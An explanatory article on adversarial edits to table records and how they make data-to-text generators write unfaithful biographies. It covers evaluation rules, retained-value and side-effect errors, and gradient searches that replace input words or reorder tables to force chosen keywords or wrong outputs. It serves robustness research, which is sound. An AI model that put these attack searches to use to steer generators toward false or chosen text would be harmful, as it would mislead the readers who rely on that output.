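# How edited names, dates and places make table-to-text models state wrong facts

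## How does a model turn a table into a biography, and what makes a statement wrong?

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of sentences from structured data, such as a weather forecast from measurements, a product description from a catalogue, or a short biography from the fact box (infobox) beside a Wikipedia article. The structured input, or record, is a list of fields, each with a value. Early systems relied on hand-written rules and on templates, which are ready-made sentences with gaps for the values. From the mid-2010s, researchers turned to neural networks that learn the task from pairs of records and texts. These networks can write more natural prose than templates, but they occasionally state something that the record does not contain. A small edit to the record, such as a swapped name or a shifted date, can cause such errors. They also occur with unedited records, and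 their causes there explain much of what goes wrong after an edit.

*Learning to generate one-sentence biographies from Wikidata* (Chisholm, Radford and Hachey, 2017) compared a template system with neural models on records from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. In a manual check of the sentences for 50 people, every fact in the template sentences matched the record, compared with 93% of the facts from the best neural model. In a separate test on 82 people, crowd workers still preferred the neural sentence for 62% of them. A typical template sentence shows why: "ollie freckingham (born 12 november 1988) is a cricketer from the united kingdom".

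### From record to sentence

Consider an invented chemist with a short infobox.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| name | Anna Keller |
| birth date | 12 March 1931 |
| birth place | Graz |
| occupation | chemist |

There is no nationality field, which will matter later. A neural text generator takes a sequence as its input, so a program first flattens the table into a single line:

name: Anna Keller | birth date: 12 March 1931 | birth place: Graz | occupation: chemist

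The punctuation varies between systems. *Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) puts special separators between field names and values, while *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) uses tags for rows and columns. The software then splits the line into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

An encoder-decoder model is a network that reads this whole input into vectors (lists of numbers), then writes the output one token at a time while consulting them. The encoder produces the vectors, and the vector for a token can reflect its surroundings, so that the "12" of a birth date need not look like the "12" of a goal tally. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token it could write next, given the record and the words already written. It picks one, appends it and repeats until it reaches an end marker. After "Anna Keller (born 12 March" nearly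 all the probability should fall on "1931". The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

P(sentence | record) = P(token 1 | record) × P(token 2 | token 1, record) × …

Attention is the part of the decoder that connects each step to the record. The decoder scores every position in the input, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the encoder's vectors. In the version that Tian and colleagues describe, the model adds this average to a second vector, which summarises the words written so far, and the sum determines the probabilities for the next token. Each word therefore depends on both the record and what usually follows the preceding words. The preceding words are enough to predict "born" or "is", but a birthplace or a profession should come from the record, and a sentence can go wrong when the model predicts it from the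 preceding words instead.

Names and numbers raise a difficulty of their own, because most of them are rare. Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, worked with a fixed vocabulary of 20,000 words, and the surname of one of their subjects, Frederick Parker-Rhodes, was not among them. A bigger vocabulary is no real cure, as Bao, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Table-to-Text*, point out, since the next record may contain a word that never occurred in training. The usual remedy is a copy mechanism. A gate, which is a number *g* between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step, divides the probability between generating a word from the vocabulary and copying one from the record:

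P(token) = *g* × P(token from the vocabulary) + (1 − *g*) × (attention on the places where the token stands in the record)

Researchers call a model with such a gate a pointer-generator. Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 0.1 and 95% of the copying attention rests on "1931". The copy route alone then gives "1931" a probability of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. If somebody changes the field to 1913 and the gate and attention stay the same, "1913" gets the same 0.86, because no term in the formula depends on whether the value is right.

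A model can copy a value correctly from a table and still put it in the wrong place. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Describing a Knowledge Base*, gave a pointer network the record of the Israeli footballer Silvi Jan, who had played 22 matches for the national team. Part of the output read "(born 22)", with the number of matches used as a birth date.

Training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the reference, the existing text that comes with each record. It does this by minimising the next-token loss, which is the sum of −log P(token | record, earlier tokens) over the tokens of the reference. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, whether it is "a" or "chemist". Lebret and colleagues acknowledged that their loss therefore treated a wrong nationality or occupation as no worse than a wrong determiner.

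BART and T5, two widely used encoder-decoders from around 2020, were first trained on large amounts of general text, mostly by restoring damaged passages. Researchers then fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of records and texts. In *uFACT*, Anders, Coca and Byrne (2022) needed only one pass through their data to fine-tune T5. These models usually have no copy gate, because they split rare words into pieces and can spell out a name from those.

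Many current systems use a decoder-only model, the design of GPT-3 and most chatbots since, which has no separate encoder. The model receives the record as part of its prompt and continues the text from there, with attention running over the record, the instructions and the half-written biography as one sequence. *SynthBio* (Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2021) used a 137-billion-parameter model of this type to draft biographies of fictional people. The prompt held three worked examples, the infobox and the opening words "Biography of" with the person's name. Human raters discarded 43% of the 8,304 drafts as beyond repair and edited 4,555 of the 4,692 they kept, though some edits concerned style or missing facts.

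What the model learned in training matters more than the missing encoder. Yuan and colleagues also gave their model only the names of real people and three sample biographies, and its text was still partly accurate. For example, it correctly named the singer Al Alberts as the founder of the Four Aces. A model trained on facts about a person can state them even when the record omits them or gives different ones. The difference is one of degree, since T5 and BART were also trained on plenty of general text. A model can't recall facts about Anna Keller, who does not exist, but it still has a great deal to guess from.

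### The texts that the models learn from

Three collections recur in this research. The largest is WikiBio, which Lebret, Grangier and Auli built from 728,321 biographies in the English Wikipedia of September 2015, pairing each infobox with the first sentence of its article. On average, the sentence has 26.1 tokens and the table has 53.1, and only 9.5 of the sentence's tokens also occur in the table. The files they released as *wikipedia biography dataset* contain the whole first paragraph, and some later work uses that longer text.

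Wang and colleagues built a dataset from Wikidata and Wikipedia in April 2018, and later work gave the name WIKIPERSON to the 100,000 people in it. Its reference texts are longer, averaging 4.2 sentences per person. Wang and colleagues also made the data cleaner by removing values from the record that the article did not mention, and sentences from the article that contained no value from the record. However, a sentence with one value from the record was kept whole, even if the record did not support the rest of it. For example, the reference for Silvi Jan still mentions her retirement in 2007, although no field in her record has that year.

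WebNLG's records are instead sets of triples, which are single facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (John E Blaha, birthPlace, San Antonio). Keller's birthplace would be (Anna Keller, birthPlace, Graz). People wrote the reference texts specifically for these triples, whereas WikiBio and WIKIPERSON reuse sentences that editors wrote for Wikipedia. Tian and colleagues count 16,095 inputs and 42,873 input-text pairs in release 2.1.

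Wikipedia editors do not limit a biography's first sentence to what the infobox contains. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, asked three crowd workers per pair whether a WikiBio reference contained only information that a reader could infer from the table. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained something extra. For example, the reference for the drummer Michael Dahlquist places him in the Seattle band Silkworm, but his infobox lists no band. The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because agreement among the workers was only fair (a Fleiss' κ of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they sometimes differed over what a table implies. Two other studies also found mismatches. Raters working for Yuan and colleagues gave WikiBio's texts a mean faithfulness score of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4.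 Chisholm and colleagues checked Wikipedia's own sentences by hand and found that 81% of the facts matched Wikidata, a lower share than in the output of their neural models.

Noise of this sort teaches a model to add facts that the record doesn't support. Suppose, using invented figures, that four in ten training pairs without a nationality field still have a nationality in the sentence. The next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so training pushes the model to put about 40% on a nationality when the field is missing. If the references mostly describe people born in Graz as "Austrian", the model will learn to write that word, and Anna Keller becomes "an Austrian chemist". Filippova discusses a similar case, in which the reference says "french writer" and the record has the profession but no nationality. She trained one model with the records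 and one without them. If the model without records gives the reference word a higher probability, and the other model would have written something else, the word probably has no support in the record. This test flags "french" but not "writer".

An editor who adds a nationality to a biography usually has a source for it. The model learns to add such details but has no sources for them, so it adds whatever is common. Parker-Rhodes was a linguist and computer scientist, among other things, but his infobox had no occupation field. One of the simpler models of Lebret and colleagues described him as an Australian rules footballer who had played for Carlton. They explain that this is the most common occupation in Wikipedia for a person who has died.

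Trained models do not reproduce all the noise in their reference texts, and their output is often cleaner than the references. In the ratings of Yuan and colleagues, a large T5 fine-tuned on WikiBio scored 3.16, while the references scored 2.5. A likely reason is that many of the extra details in the references, such as "Silkworm", are too particular to predict. But the model scored 3.16 with beam search, which keeps the few most probable continuations at each step. When the same model drew its words at random from the more probable ones, the score fell to 2.3. The model therefore still gives unsupported continuations a fair share of the probability, and the decoding procedure determines how many of them appear in the text.

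To test the effect of noise, Anders and colleagues fine-tuned T5 once on an uncurated version of WebNLG and once on a filtered fifth of it. The score on PARENT, an automatic metric that compares a text with both the reference and the table, was 33.3 with the uncurated set and 43.6 with the filtered one. Filtering can also change the mix of topics and sentence types, so some of the gain may not come from faithfulness, but removing four fifths of the data would normally lower the score.

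### Unsupported and untrue

The WikiBio infobox for Frank Lino gives his birth date, his birthplace in Brooklyn and a caption, "FBI surveillance photo", but no occupation. According to his Wikipedia article, he was a caporegime, or captain, in the Bonanno crime family and later an informant. From the unedited record, a pointer-generator that Tian and colleagues trained as a baseline wrote that he "is an American criminal defense attorney". Tian and colleagues note a loose link between this phrase and the "FBI" in the caption. They conjecture that such errors arise when the decoder favors fluent wording and gives the source too little weight. A copy mechanism could not have supplied the right occupation, because the infobox had none to copy.

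The record does not support the sentence about Lino, and the sentence is also false. Either fault can occur without the other. If the model had written that Lino belonged to the Bonanno family, the statement would have been true but still unsupported. An output is called faithful if it states only what the given record supports, whether or not the record is true. Faithfulness errors fall into several classes, from additions to misplaced values, and all of them are judged against the record alone.

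Researchers use different rules to judge whether a statement is wrong. Dhingra and colleagues told their raters to count any additional information against a sentence, "even if it is true/valuable information". Tian and colleagues accepted anything supported by the table or the reference, so a true extra detail from Wikipedia would pass. Filippova accepted the table plus non-expert background knowledge, with "mostly faithful" as a middle grade that her raters often used for inferences such as French from a birthplace in Paris. The choice of rule may change the results considerably. Tian and colleagues and Filippova both had raters judge the same earlier system on WikiBio. Its output was rated faithful in 66.4% of cases in the first study and 41% in the second, or 55% with the middle grade included. The samples were different (500 sentences and 200), but that alone is unlikely to explain so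 wide a gap. Calling Anna Keller "Austrian" is unsupported under a strict rule but a fair guess under a lenient one, and it may well be false, since many people born in Graz are not Austrian.

The opposite fault is a sentence that matches its table but is false because the table is wrong. Parker-Rhodes's biography shows how this can happen. The text of his Wikipedia article gave his birth date as 21 March 1914 and his death date as 21 November 1987. All three versions of the neural model that Lebret and colleagues tried wrote 21 November 1914 and 2 March 1987, correctly copying the dates in the infobox. Lebret and colleagues suspect that a contributor edited either the text or the infobox and forgot to change the other. At least one of the two accounts is false, and reading the infobox more carefully would not show which.

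An attacker can create the same situation deliberately. Suppose Keller were a real person born in 1931, and someone changed her birth year in the record to 1913. A model that then writes "born 12 March 1913" is working as designed, and its sentence is wrong only in the second sense, because the error is in the record. If the model writes 1931 anyway, the sentence is true but unfaithful to the record. Whether a user should want that depends on whether the edit was a forgery or a correction, which the model cannot check.

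## What counts as a successful attack when an edit can change the right answer?

To attack a model, researchers edit its input slightly and look for a large failure in the output. Edits to an image can be too faint to see, so the correct label stays the same, but changing one word or digit in a text can change what the correct output is. Researchers who attack a table-to-text model therefore need a rule for distinguishing the model's errors from correct responses to the new input.

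### A rule from machine translation

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed a rule for this in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* and tested it on translation. An edit counts as adversarial if it preserves the meaning of the source and destroys the meaning of the output. Earlier work had mostly measured only the damage to the output. By that measure, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" in the source is a successful attack because the new translation is far from the old reference, even though a good translator would change the translation in the same way.

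The rule needs two numbers. Source similarity, s_src, compares the original input with the edited one on a scale from 0 to 1. The target relative score decrease, d_tgt, is the share of its score that the translation loses:

d_tgt = (s_tgt before the edit − s_tgt after the edit) / s_tgt before the edit

Here s_tgt is the similarity between the model's translation and the reference translation. If the score does not fall, d_tgt is 0. The division makes results comparable between languages, because scores for an easy pair such as French and English start higher and have further to drop. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers, and for cases that call for a single one they define the success of an attack as

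S = s_src + d_tgt

An S above 1 means that d_tgt is larger than 1 − s_src, so the output has lost more than the input has.

These formulas can use any measure of similarity. Michel and colleagues compared three automatic measures with human ratings and chose chrF, which scores the overlap of short character sequences in two texts. It matched the ratings only loosely, with correlations of 0.586 for French and 0.497 for English, but it did better than BLEU, the usual translation score, which works on whole words and reached 0.415 and 0.357.

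One of the models they attacked was a word-based LSTM, an older type of encoder-decoder, that translated French into English. They replaced three words in each sentence using a gradient search, which uses the model's parameters to look for the most harmful change. In one version of the attack, any word could be used as a replacement. In another, the replacement had to be one of the original word's ten nearest neighbours in the model's vector space. In a third, it had to be a misspelling with swapped letters, such as "Puorquoi" for "Pourquoi".

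| Replacement | Source similarity | Target decrease | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Character swap | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Only the character swaps score above the threshold of 1. The unrestricted attack damaged the translations most, but it also damaged the source most, and it falls short of the threshold by 0.001. That margin means little, because the same attack reaches 1.005 on a version of the model that splits words into pieces. Character swaps, however, averaged above 1 for every model and language pair that Michel and colleagues tried.

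Averages can miss errors that are visible in single sentences. The model correctly translated "C'était en Juillet 1969" as "This was in July 1969." After swaps in two of the source words, the output became "This is. in 1969." The month was missing, but d_tgt was 0 because the garbled version scored at least as well against the reference ("This is from July, 1969") as the correct one had. If a biography lost a fact this way, the score would not show it.

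### When the right answer moves

A fact-preserving edit changes only the form of a record, such as its spelling, the order of its fields or the format of a date, so the output should still state the same facts. A fact-changing edit changes a value, so a faithful output must state something different. The formulas above work tolerably for fact-preserving edits, but for fact-changing edits they can give the opposite of the correct result.

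Changing the birth year of Anna Keller, the invented chemist, from 1931 to 1913 alters 2 of the 87 characters in the flattened line, and the chrF between the two versions is about 0.939. For comparison, 90% of the French sentence pairs that raters found essentially equal in meaning scored above 0.78. Suppose that the reference and the model's original output are both "Anna Keller (born 12 March 1931) was a chemist from Graz." If the model writes 1913 after the edit, its chrF against the old reference drops by 0.096, from 1 to about 0.904. S is then 1.035, so the faithful sentence counts as a successful attack. If the model still writes 1931, its chrF doesn't drop, S stays at 0.939, and the model appears robust.

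Part of the problem is that chrF doesn't measure how much a change of two digits matters. Michel and colleagues also wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for human raters, where level 2 is "Some key information is different". A rater would presumably give the two versions of Keller's record a 2, so the edit would fail the requirement to preserve meaning. This applies the rule correctly, but it excludes the edits that matter most for tables.

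Their method of swapping letters has the same problem. People can read "Puorquoi" easily because only one French word fits. But the method swaps two neighbouring characters and leaves the first and last in place, so it can only turn "1931" into "1391", and a reader cannot recover the original year from that. Names have much the same problem, since adding one letter turns Keller into Kellner, which is another surname.

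A large edit can also leave every fact unchanged. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a library of 68 ways to rewrite a text and measures whether the meaning survives. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate texts, compared 313 pairs of originals and rewrites. The size of an edit had a rank correlation of −0.37 with the rate at which the judge found the meaning unchanged. Tran calls the two nearly orthogonal, which overstates their independence, but the correlation is too weak to justify sorting edits by size. The judge accepted every rewrite in the family that covers dates, abbreviations and quotation marks. Even so, a new date format is safe only if it is unambiguous. British readers would read 12/03/1931 as 12 March, while American readers would read it as 3 December.

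Reordering a table can change nearly the whole input string without changing any facts. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffled the rows and columns of tables and had language models answer questions about them. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for agreement with the correct ones. On one dataset, the score of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, fell from 0.47 to 0.33 after a random shuffle and to 0.26 after the most harmful shuffle found by a search. Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *Robust (Controlled) Table-to-Text Generation with Structure-Aware Equivariance Learning* (2022), also describe earlier table-to-text systems as brittle when the layout changes.

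Before shuffling, Dong and colleagues removed questions about things like the first or last row, because the answers depend on the order. Order can matter in infoboxes too. Keller's occupation can come before her birthplace without changing any facts, but a footballer's clubs may be listed in the order he played for them. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which facts an edit affects.

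*Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) raises a related objection to the meaning-preserving rule in translation research. In its example, one replacement in a Chinese sentence changes "huge" to "light", so the translation should no longer be compared with the old reference. The paper restates the rule with two separate thresholds, one for source similarity and one for the loss in the translation. S allows a badly damaged source to pass if the output is damaged badly enough. The separate thresholds prevent this, but the restated rule still compares the translation with the old reference.

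Zhang and colleagues suggested a way around this in 2021. They translate the edited sentence into the other language and back, then compare the result with the edited sentence, so they don't need a reference. But translating back requires a second model, and either model may have caused a poor result. In the "light" example, the forward translation was good and the backward one was bad. Lai and colleagues therefore add a round trip that starts from the other language, to check whether the backward model caused the error.

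The same idea would work for tables. A program would extract the facts from a generated biography and compare them with the edited record. This would have the same weakness, because a mistake in extraction would look like an error by the generator.

Using the wrong reference can affect training as well as scoring. Michel and colleagues also trained their French-English model on edited sentences only, each paired with the translation of the original. With unrestricted edits, the model's chrF on ordinary test sentences fell from 55.67 to 53.39 (out of 100). With character swaps, it was almost unchanged at 55.60. They think the score probably dropped because many of the old translations no longer fitted the edited sentences.

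### Writing down the expected output first

Edits to records are easier to judge than edits to sentences because the new value in a field determines the correct statement about that field. A tester can list what the output should state before running the model, then check each field of the output against that list. After the edit to Keller's record, the output should give the name as Anna Keller, the birth date as 12 March 1913, the birthplace as Graz and the occupation as chemist. It can use any wording but should state no other facts.

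| Output for the edited record | Result |
|---|---|
| Anna Keller (born 12 March 1913) was a chemist from Graz. | edit followed |
| Anna Keller (born 12 March 1931) was a chemist from Graz. | retained value |
| Anna Keller (born 12 March 1913) was a physicist from Graz. | side-effect error |
| Anna Keller was a chemist from Graz. | omission |

A retained value is an original or memorised value that the model outputs instead of the edited one. If the output gives the original birth year, 1931, the model must have got it from training or by chance, because the edited input no longer contains it. An output of 1919, which is neither the original year nor the edited one, would be wrong but not a retained value.

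A side-effect error is a wrong statement about an unedited field. The same sentence can also contain a retained value, so the check has to cover each field separately.

Omissions are harder to classify. A sentence without a birth date is still faithful, but if the date disappears only after the edit, the edit has removed a fact. Omissions therefore need to be counted separately. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect result by leaving out any fact it was likely to get wrong.

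The output for the original record also matters, because if the model already called Keller a physicist before the edit, the edit did not cause the error. An attack can reasonably be counted as successful when the output for the original record is faithful to that record and the output for the edited record is not faithful to the edited record. This covers both kinds of edit, since the two records state the same facts after a fact-preserving edit. If the model picks its words partly at random, one run on each record is not enough, because two runs on the same record can also differ.

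Overall accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. Tran reports an experiment in which models answered multiple-choice questions after an edit replaced some words with easily confused ones. About fifty answers changed for each model, but accuracy barely moved because roughly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A tester who compares only the share of correct birth dates before and after an edit could miss errors in the same way.

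Some records have no correct output after an edit. If Keller's record also said that she died in 2001 at the age of 70, an edited birth year of 1913 would contradict those fields, and no sentence could agree with all of them. The tester would have to change the age too, or choose another record. Inferences cause a similar problem. A rater who accepts "Austrian" for someone born in Graz should count the same word as an error once the birthplace is changed to Lyon.

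The three failures in the table exclude cases where the model faithfully repeats a forged record, because the fault is then in the data. If testers counted every false sentence as a successful attack, a perfectly faithful model would score worst, and a model that ignored the record and recited what it remembered would score well. Forgeries should be stopped in the data, for example by comparing each record with its sources before any model reads it.

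### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

Retained values and side-effect errors are opposite faults. Niu and Bansal (2018) name this contrast for dialogue models in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. They call a model over-sensitive if its response changes after an edit that keeps the meaning, and over-stable if its response stays the same after an edit that changes the meaning. They tested for over-sensitivity with edits such as paraphrases and grammatical mistakes, and for over-stability by negating verbs or replacing words with their opposites. For example, they changed "You need to install Ubuntu" to "You need to uninstall Ubuntu".

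Niu and Bansal's main test used conversations about technical problems with Ubuntu, a computer operating system. They scored the model's replies from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the original human replies, counting technical verbs and nouns separately. Machine-made paraphrases cut one encoder-decoder's scores from 5.94 to 4.25 for verbs and from 3.52 to 2.48 for nouns, a sign of over-sensitivity. Negation left the scores at 6.06 and 3.42, with no statistically significant change. Steady scores would be a good result after a paraphrase, but Niu and Bansal read them as a failure after negation, because the old reply no longer fits a negated request.

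Niu and Bansal's evidence for over-stability is weaker than it looks, because scores of around 6 out of 100 have little room to fall. The replies did change after negation. In a separate comparison of word vectors, the average similarity between replies before and after negation was 0.69, against 0.96 for the conversations themselves. But the new replies were no further from the original human reply than the old ones had been. Niu and Bansal could only test whether the model moved away from that human reply, because nobody had written the correct reply to the negated request, whereas the correct new value is known when a record is edited.

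A model can also have both faults at once, or be over-stable towards one part of its input and responsive to another. In a second experiment by Niu and Bansal, two programs chatted to find the one entry that their private lists had in common. They succeeded 94% of the time, and 95% when random words replaced everything in the messages except the names of entities such as schools and companies. The rate fell to 77% when misleading names of the same category replaced the real ones. The programs evidently used the names and ignored the rest of the messages.

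Changing one fact in a record tests a model for both over-stability and over-sensitivity, because the edited field should change in the output and all the others should stay the same. The model is over-stable if it keeps the edited field's old value (a retained value) and over-sensitive if it wrongly changes another field (a side-effect error).

Over-stability, seen in models from 2018, persists in recent ones. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave 50 programming problems to six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They flipped single words that determined the task, such as "max" to "min", and ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problem. About 46% still passed, and Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as having adapted. This count is rough because a broken program also fails the old tests, and about 8 to 15% of the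 problems went unsolved even without an edit. Conversely, a correct program would look over-stable if the flip happened not to alter the task.

The name of the function that the models had to write usually described the original task, and it stayed in the prompt after the flip. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with a neutral word, the share of programs that passed the old tests dropped from 46% to 34%. A person's name in an edited infobox may similarly act as a cue to a text that the model has already seen.

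## How are harmful edits found, and how does this differ from attacking a classifier?

Even a short record allows too many possible edits to test them all, so researchers use the model's scores or parameters to decide which ones to try. Much of this work began with classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of labels. The same methods work on text generators, but it is harder to define the goal of the search and to tell when it has succeeded.

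### One label or many words

Suppose a classifier sorts infoboxes into scientists, athletes and politicians. It computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and picks the highest. For Anna Keller, the invented chemist, the logits might be 3.1, 1.2 and 0.4, so "scientist" leads by 1.9. The inputs where the top two labels tie form the decision boundary, and an attack succeeds when an edit moves the record across it. The attacker only has to reduce the correct label's lead and can stop once it is negative. An edit that cuts the lead from 1.9 to 0.1 fails because the label is still "scientist".

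A text generator makes a choice like this for every token, from a whole vocabulary. The word-based translation models that Michel and colleagues attacked had 40,000 words to choose from at each step. Most possible outputs are gibberish, but many are fluent and wrong, and many others are correct but worded differently. A change in the output therefore doesn't prove that the model made an error.

Edits can also damage generated text to different degrees, whereas a classifier's label either changes or stays the same. Michel and colleagues misspelled three words in a French sentence about reinvesting money in lawsuits. The translation changed from "They direct it directly by engaging more cases." to "de plus.", a fragment of the French source, and its score fell by 84%. In the sentence about July 1969, a similar attack removed only the month.

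### Searching for the most harmful word

To search for damage of this kind, an attacker needs a single number that rises as the output gets worse. Michel and colleagues add up a term for each token of the correct output:

L = Σ log(1 − P(token *t* | edited input, correct tokens before *t*))

Each term grows as the model becomes less likely to write the correct token. In three steps, the search replaces one input word to make L as large as possible.

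First, the attacker runs the model on the original input and computes L.

Second, the attacker computes the gradient of L at each input word. A model represents every word as a vector, and the gradient is a vector of the same length that shows how L would change if the word's vector moved slightly in each direction. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the input words.

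Third, the attacker estimates the effect of every possible replacement with a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

estimated change in L = (vector of new word − vector of old word) · gradient at old word

In a simplified example where vectors have only two entries, the word "occupation" in Keller's record has the vector (1, 2), and the gradient there is (3, −1). Replacing it with "profession", at (1.5, 2), gives an estimated change of 0.5 × 3 + 0 × (−1) = 1.5. For "job", at (2, 1), the estimate is 3 + 1 = 4. For "work", at (0, 3), it is −4, so the correct sentence should become more likely. The search would choose "job" unless a replacement elsewhere in the record had a higher estimate.

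With 15 input words and a vocabulary of 40,000, there are 600,000 possible replacements. Running the model on each would take far too long, but a single matrix multiplication gives all the dot products. To replace several words, Michel and colleagues repeat the search, keeping each earlier replacement. This can miss the best combination, but trying all combinations would be impractical. They also found that the attacks worked better when they kept only the sign of each gradient entry.

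The estimate assumes that L changes linearly, which is safe only for small moves, but the vectors of two words can be far apart. Limiting replacements to a word's ten nearest neighbours is meant to keep the moves small and preserve meaning, but neighbours are often not synonyms. In one example, the search replaced "Pourquoi" (why) with "interrogez" (interrogate). The limit would suit infoboxes even less. The nearest neighbours of "Graz" are probably other towns, and those of "1931" other years, so the replacements would tend to change facts.

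The character-swap constraint has a different purpose in a word-based model. Michel and colleagues accept a misspelling only if it is not in the vocabulary, and if swapping letters doesn't produce one, they repeat the last letter until the word is unknown. A generic marker then replaces the word in the model's input. Models that split words into pieces can still use parts of a misspelling, and they lost less of their score. For French-English, character swaps lowered the LSTM's score by 23.6% in the word-based version and 19.8% in the version that splits words. The losses were 21.8% and 17.9% for the Transformer, the newer design behind T5, BART and today's chatbots. Neither design was safer overall, since among the word-based models the Transformer lost less than the LSTM to character swaps but more to nearest neighbours (18.6% against 15.2%).

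The loss weights every token equally, so the search may pick an edit that changes only the wording. If Keller's biography begins "The chemist Anna Keller" after an edit, L rises although no fact is wrong. The loss is also computed at each step as if the earlier tokens were correct. In use, a model that has written a wrong word continues from that word, so one early error can cause others that the loss doesn't measure.

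The choice of loss also affects which edits a search favours. Dong and colleagues, who shuffled the rows and columns of tables to mislead question-answering models, maximise the ordinary next-token loss, −log P, summed over the tokens of the correct answer. Cutting a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.5 adds 3.9 to the loss of Michel and colleagues but only 0.7 to the next-token loss. Cutting it from 0.5 to 0.01 adds 0.7 to the loss of Michel and colleagues and 3.9 to the next-token loss. A search that maximises the next-token loss can therefore score well by making an already doubtful token almost impossible, even when the model would no longer have written it.

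A table with eight columns and eight rows below its header has about 1.6 billion orderings, too many to test one by one. Reordering also doesn't replace any words, so Dong and colleagues adapt the gradient search. They write an ordering as a grid of zeros and ones that assigns each row to a new place, then let the entries take values in between. A row can then be partly in one place and partly in another, which lets the gradient adjust the grid gradually. A penalty pushes the entries back towards 0 or 1, and at the end an algorithm picks the closest real ordering.

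The gradient search worked best, but much simpler methods came close. It cut the score of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 0.47 to 0.26, while the lowest-scoring of 20 random shuffles brought it to 0.30 and a search that needed only the model's outputs brought it to 0.29. A tester could try all 24 possible orders of Keller's four fields, but an infobox with twelve fields has 479 million.

### Choosing the words of the output

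*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), an early attack on text generators, targeted two word-based LSTM encoder-decoders, one that summarises news sentences and one that translates English into German. The method could always change the output in some way, so Cheng and colleagues skipped that goal and set two harder, more specific ones.

The first goal is an output that differs from the original at every position. At each position, the search compares the logit of the original word with the highest logit of any other word:

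L = Σ max(−ε, logit of original word − highest logit of another word)

The search minimizes L. The difference is the same kind of lead as in the classifier, so the sentence becomes a series of classification problems that the attack must solve together. The small number ε sets how far the original word must fall behind. Once the word is that far behind, lowering its probability further does not reduce L, so the search can work on positions where the original word still leads.

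The second goal is an output that contains certain keywords in any position. For each keyword, the loss uses the position where that keyword is closest to having the highest logit. If a keyword already has the highest logit at some position, the loss ignores that position for the remaining keywords, so that two keywords don't compete for it.

Instead of testing one replacement at a time, Cheng and colleagues adjust the vectors of all the input words together. They first tried to find the best vectors and then round each one to the nearest real word. With keywords as the goal, this failed on all 100 sentences they tested, because the nearest real word was often far away. Their final method therefore rounds to real words after every step, and adds two penalties to the loss:

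L + λ₁ × Σ (size of each word's change) + λ₂ × Σ (distance to the nearest real word)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty, a group lasso, treats all the entries of a word's vector as one group and tends to push small changes to exactly zero, so most words stay the same. The second keeps the search close to the vectors of real words.

| Goal | Summaries: success (words changed) | Translations: success (words changed) |
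|---|---|---|
| Different at every position | 86.0% (2.2) | 89.4% (3.5) |
| One keyword | 99.8% (2.0) | 100.0% (1.8) |
| Two keywords | 96.5% (5.0) | 91.0% (4.0) |
| Three keywords | 43.0% (8.9) | 69.6% (5.3) |

The summaries in the table come from Gigaword, a collection of news texts, and two other collections gave similar results. The news sentences averaged 30 words, but the sentences to be translated averaged 11.5, so placing three keywords in a translation meant replacing nearly half of the source.

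These success rates do not show how often the output was wrong. Changing "Anna Keller was a chemist from Graz" to "Chemist Anna Keller was from Graz" counts as a complete success under the first criterion because no word is in its old position, even though the facts are the same. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, the summary changed from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", which shares three words with the original and is arguably better.

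In other examples, the edit changed what the source said. One article began "north korea is entering its fourth winter", and the keywords were "police" and "arrest". The search changed the opening to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", and the summary became "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". The new input mentions detectives and an arrest, so the summary is not much stranger than the edited source.

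To check that their edits preserved meaning, Cheng and colleagues ran 500 sentences through a sentiment classifier, and only 2.2% changed class. But changing Keller's birthplace from Graz to Lyon would hardly affect a sentiment classifier's output.

### Are generators harder to attack than classifiers?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that text generators are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers, for two reasons. First, an attacker can change an image by amounts too small to see, but words are discrete and can't be changed by such small amounts. Second, a generator has an almost unlimited number of possible outputs, while an image classifier has perhaps 10 or 1,000 labels.

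The first reason concerns the input and also applies to text classifiers, so comparing a text generator with an image classifier cannot show which part of the difference comes from the output. Cheng and colleagues also took the image classifier results from earlier work instead of attacking any image classifiers themselves.

The second reason depends on the attacker's goal. Forcing a generator to write a particular sentence is harder than forcing a classifier to give a particular label. But if any change to the output counts as success, the generator is the easier target, because the attacker can change any of its tokens, while a classifier makes only one decision. The 100% success rate also suggests that the generator is easier to attack in this sense.

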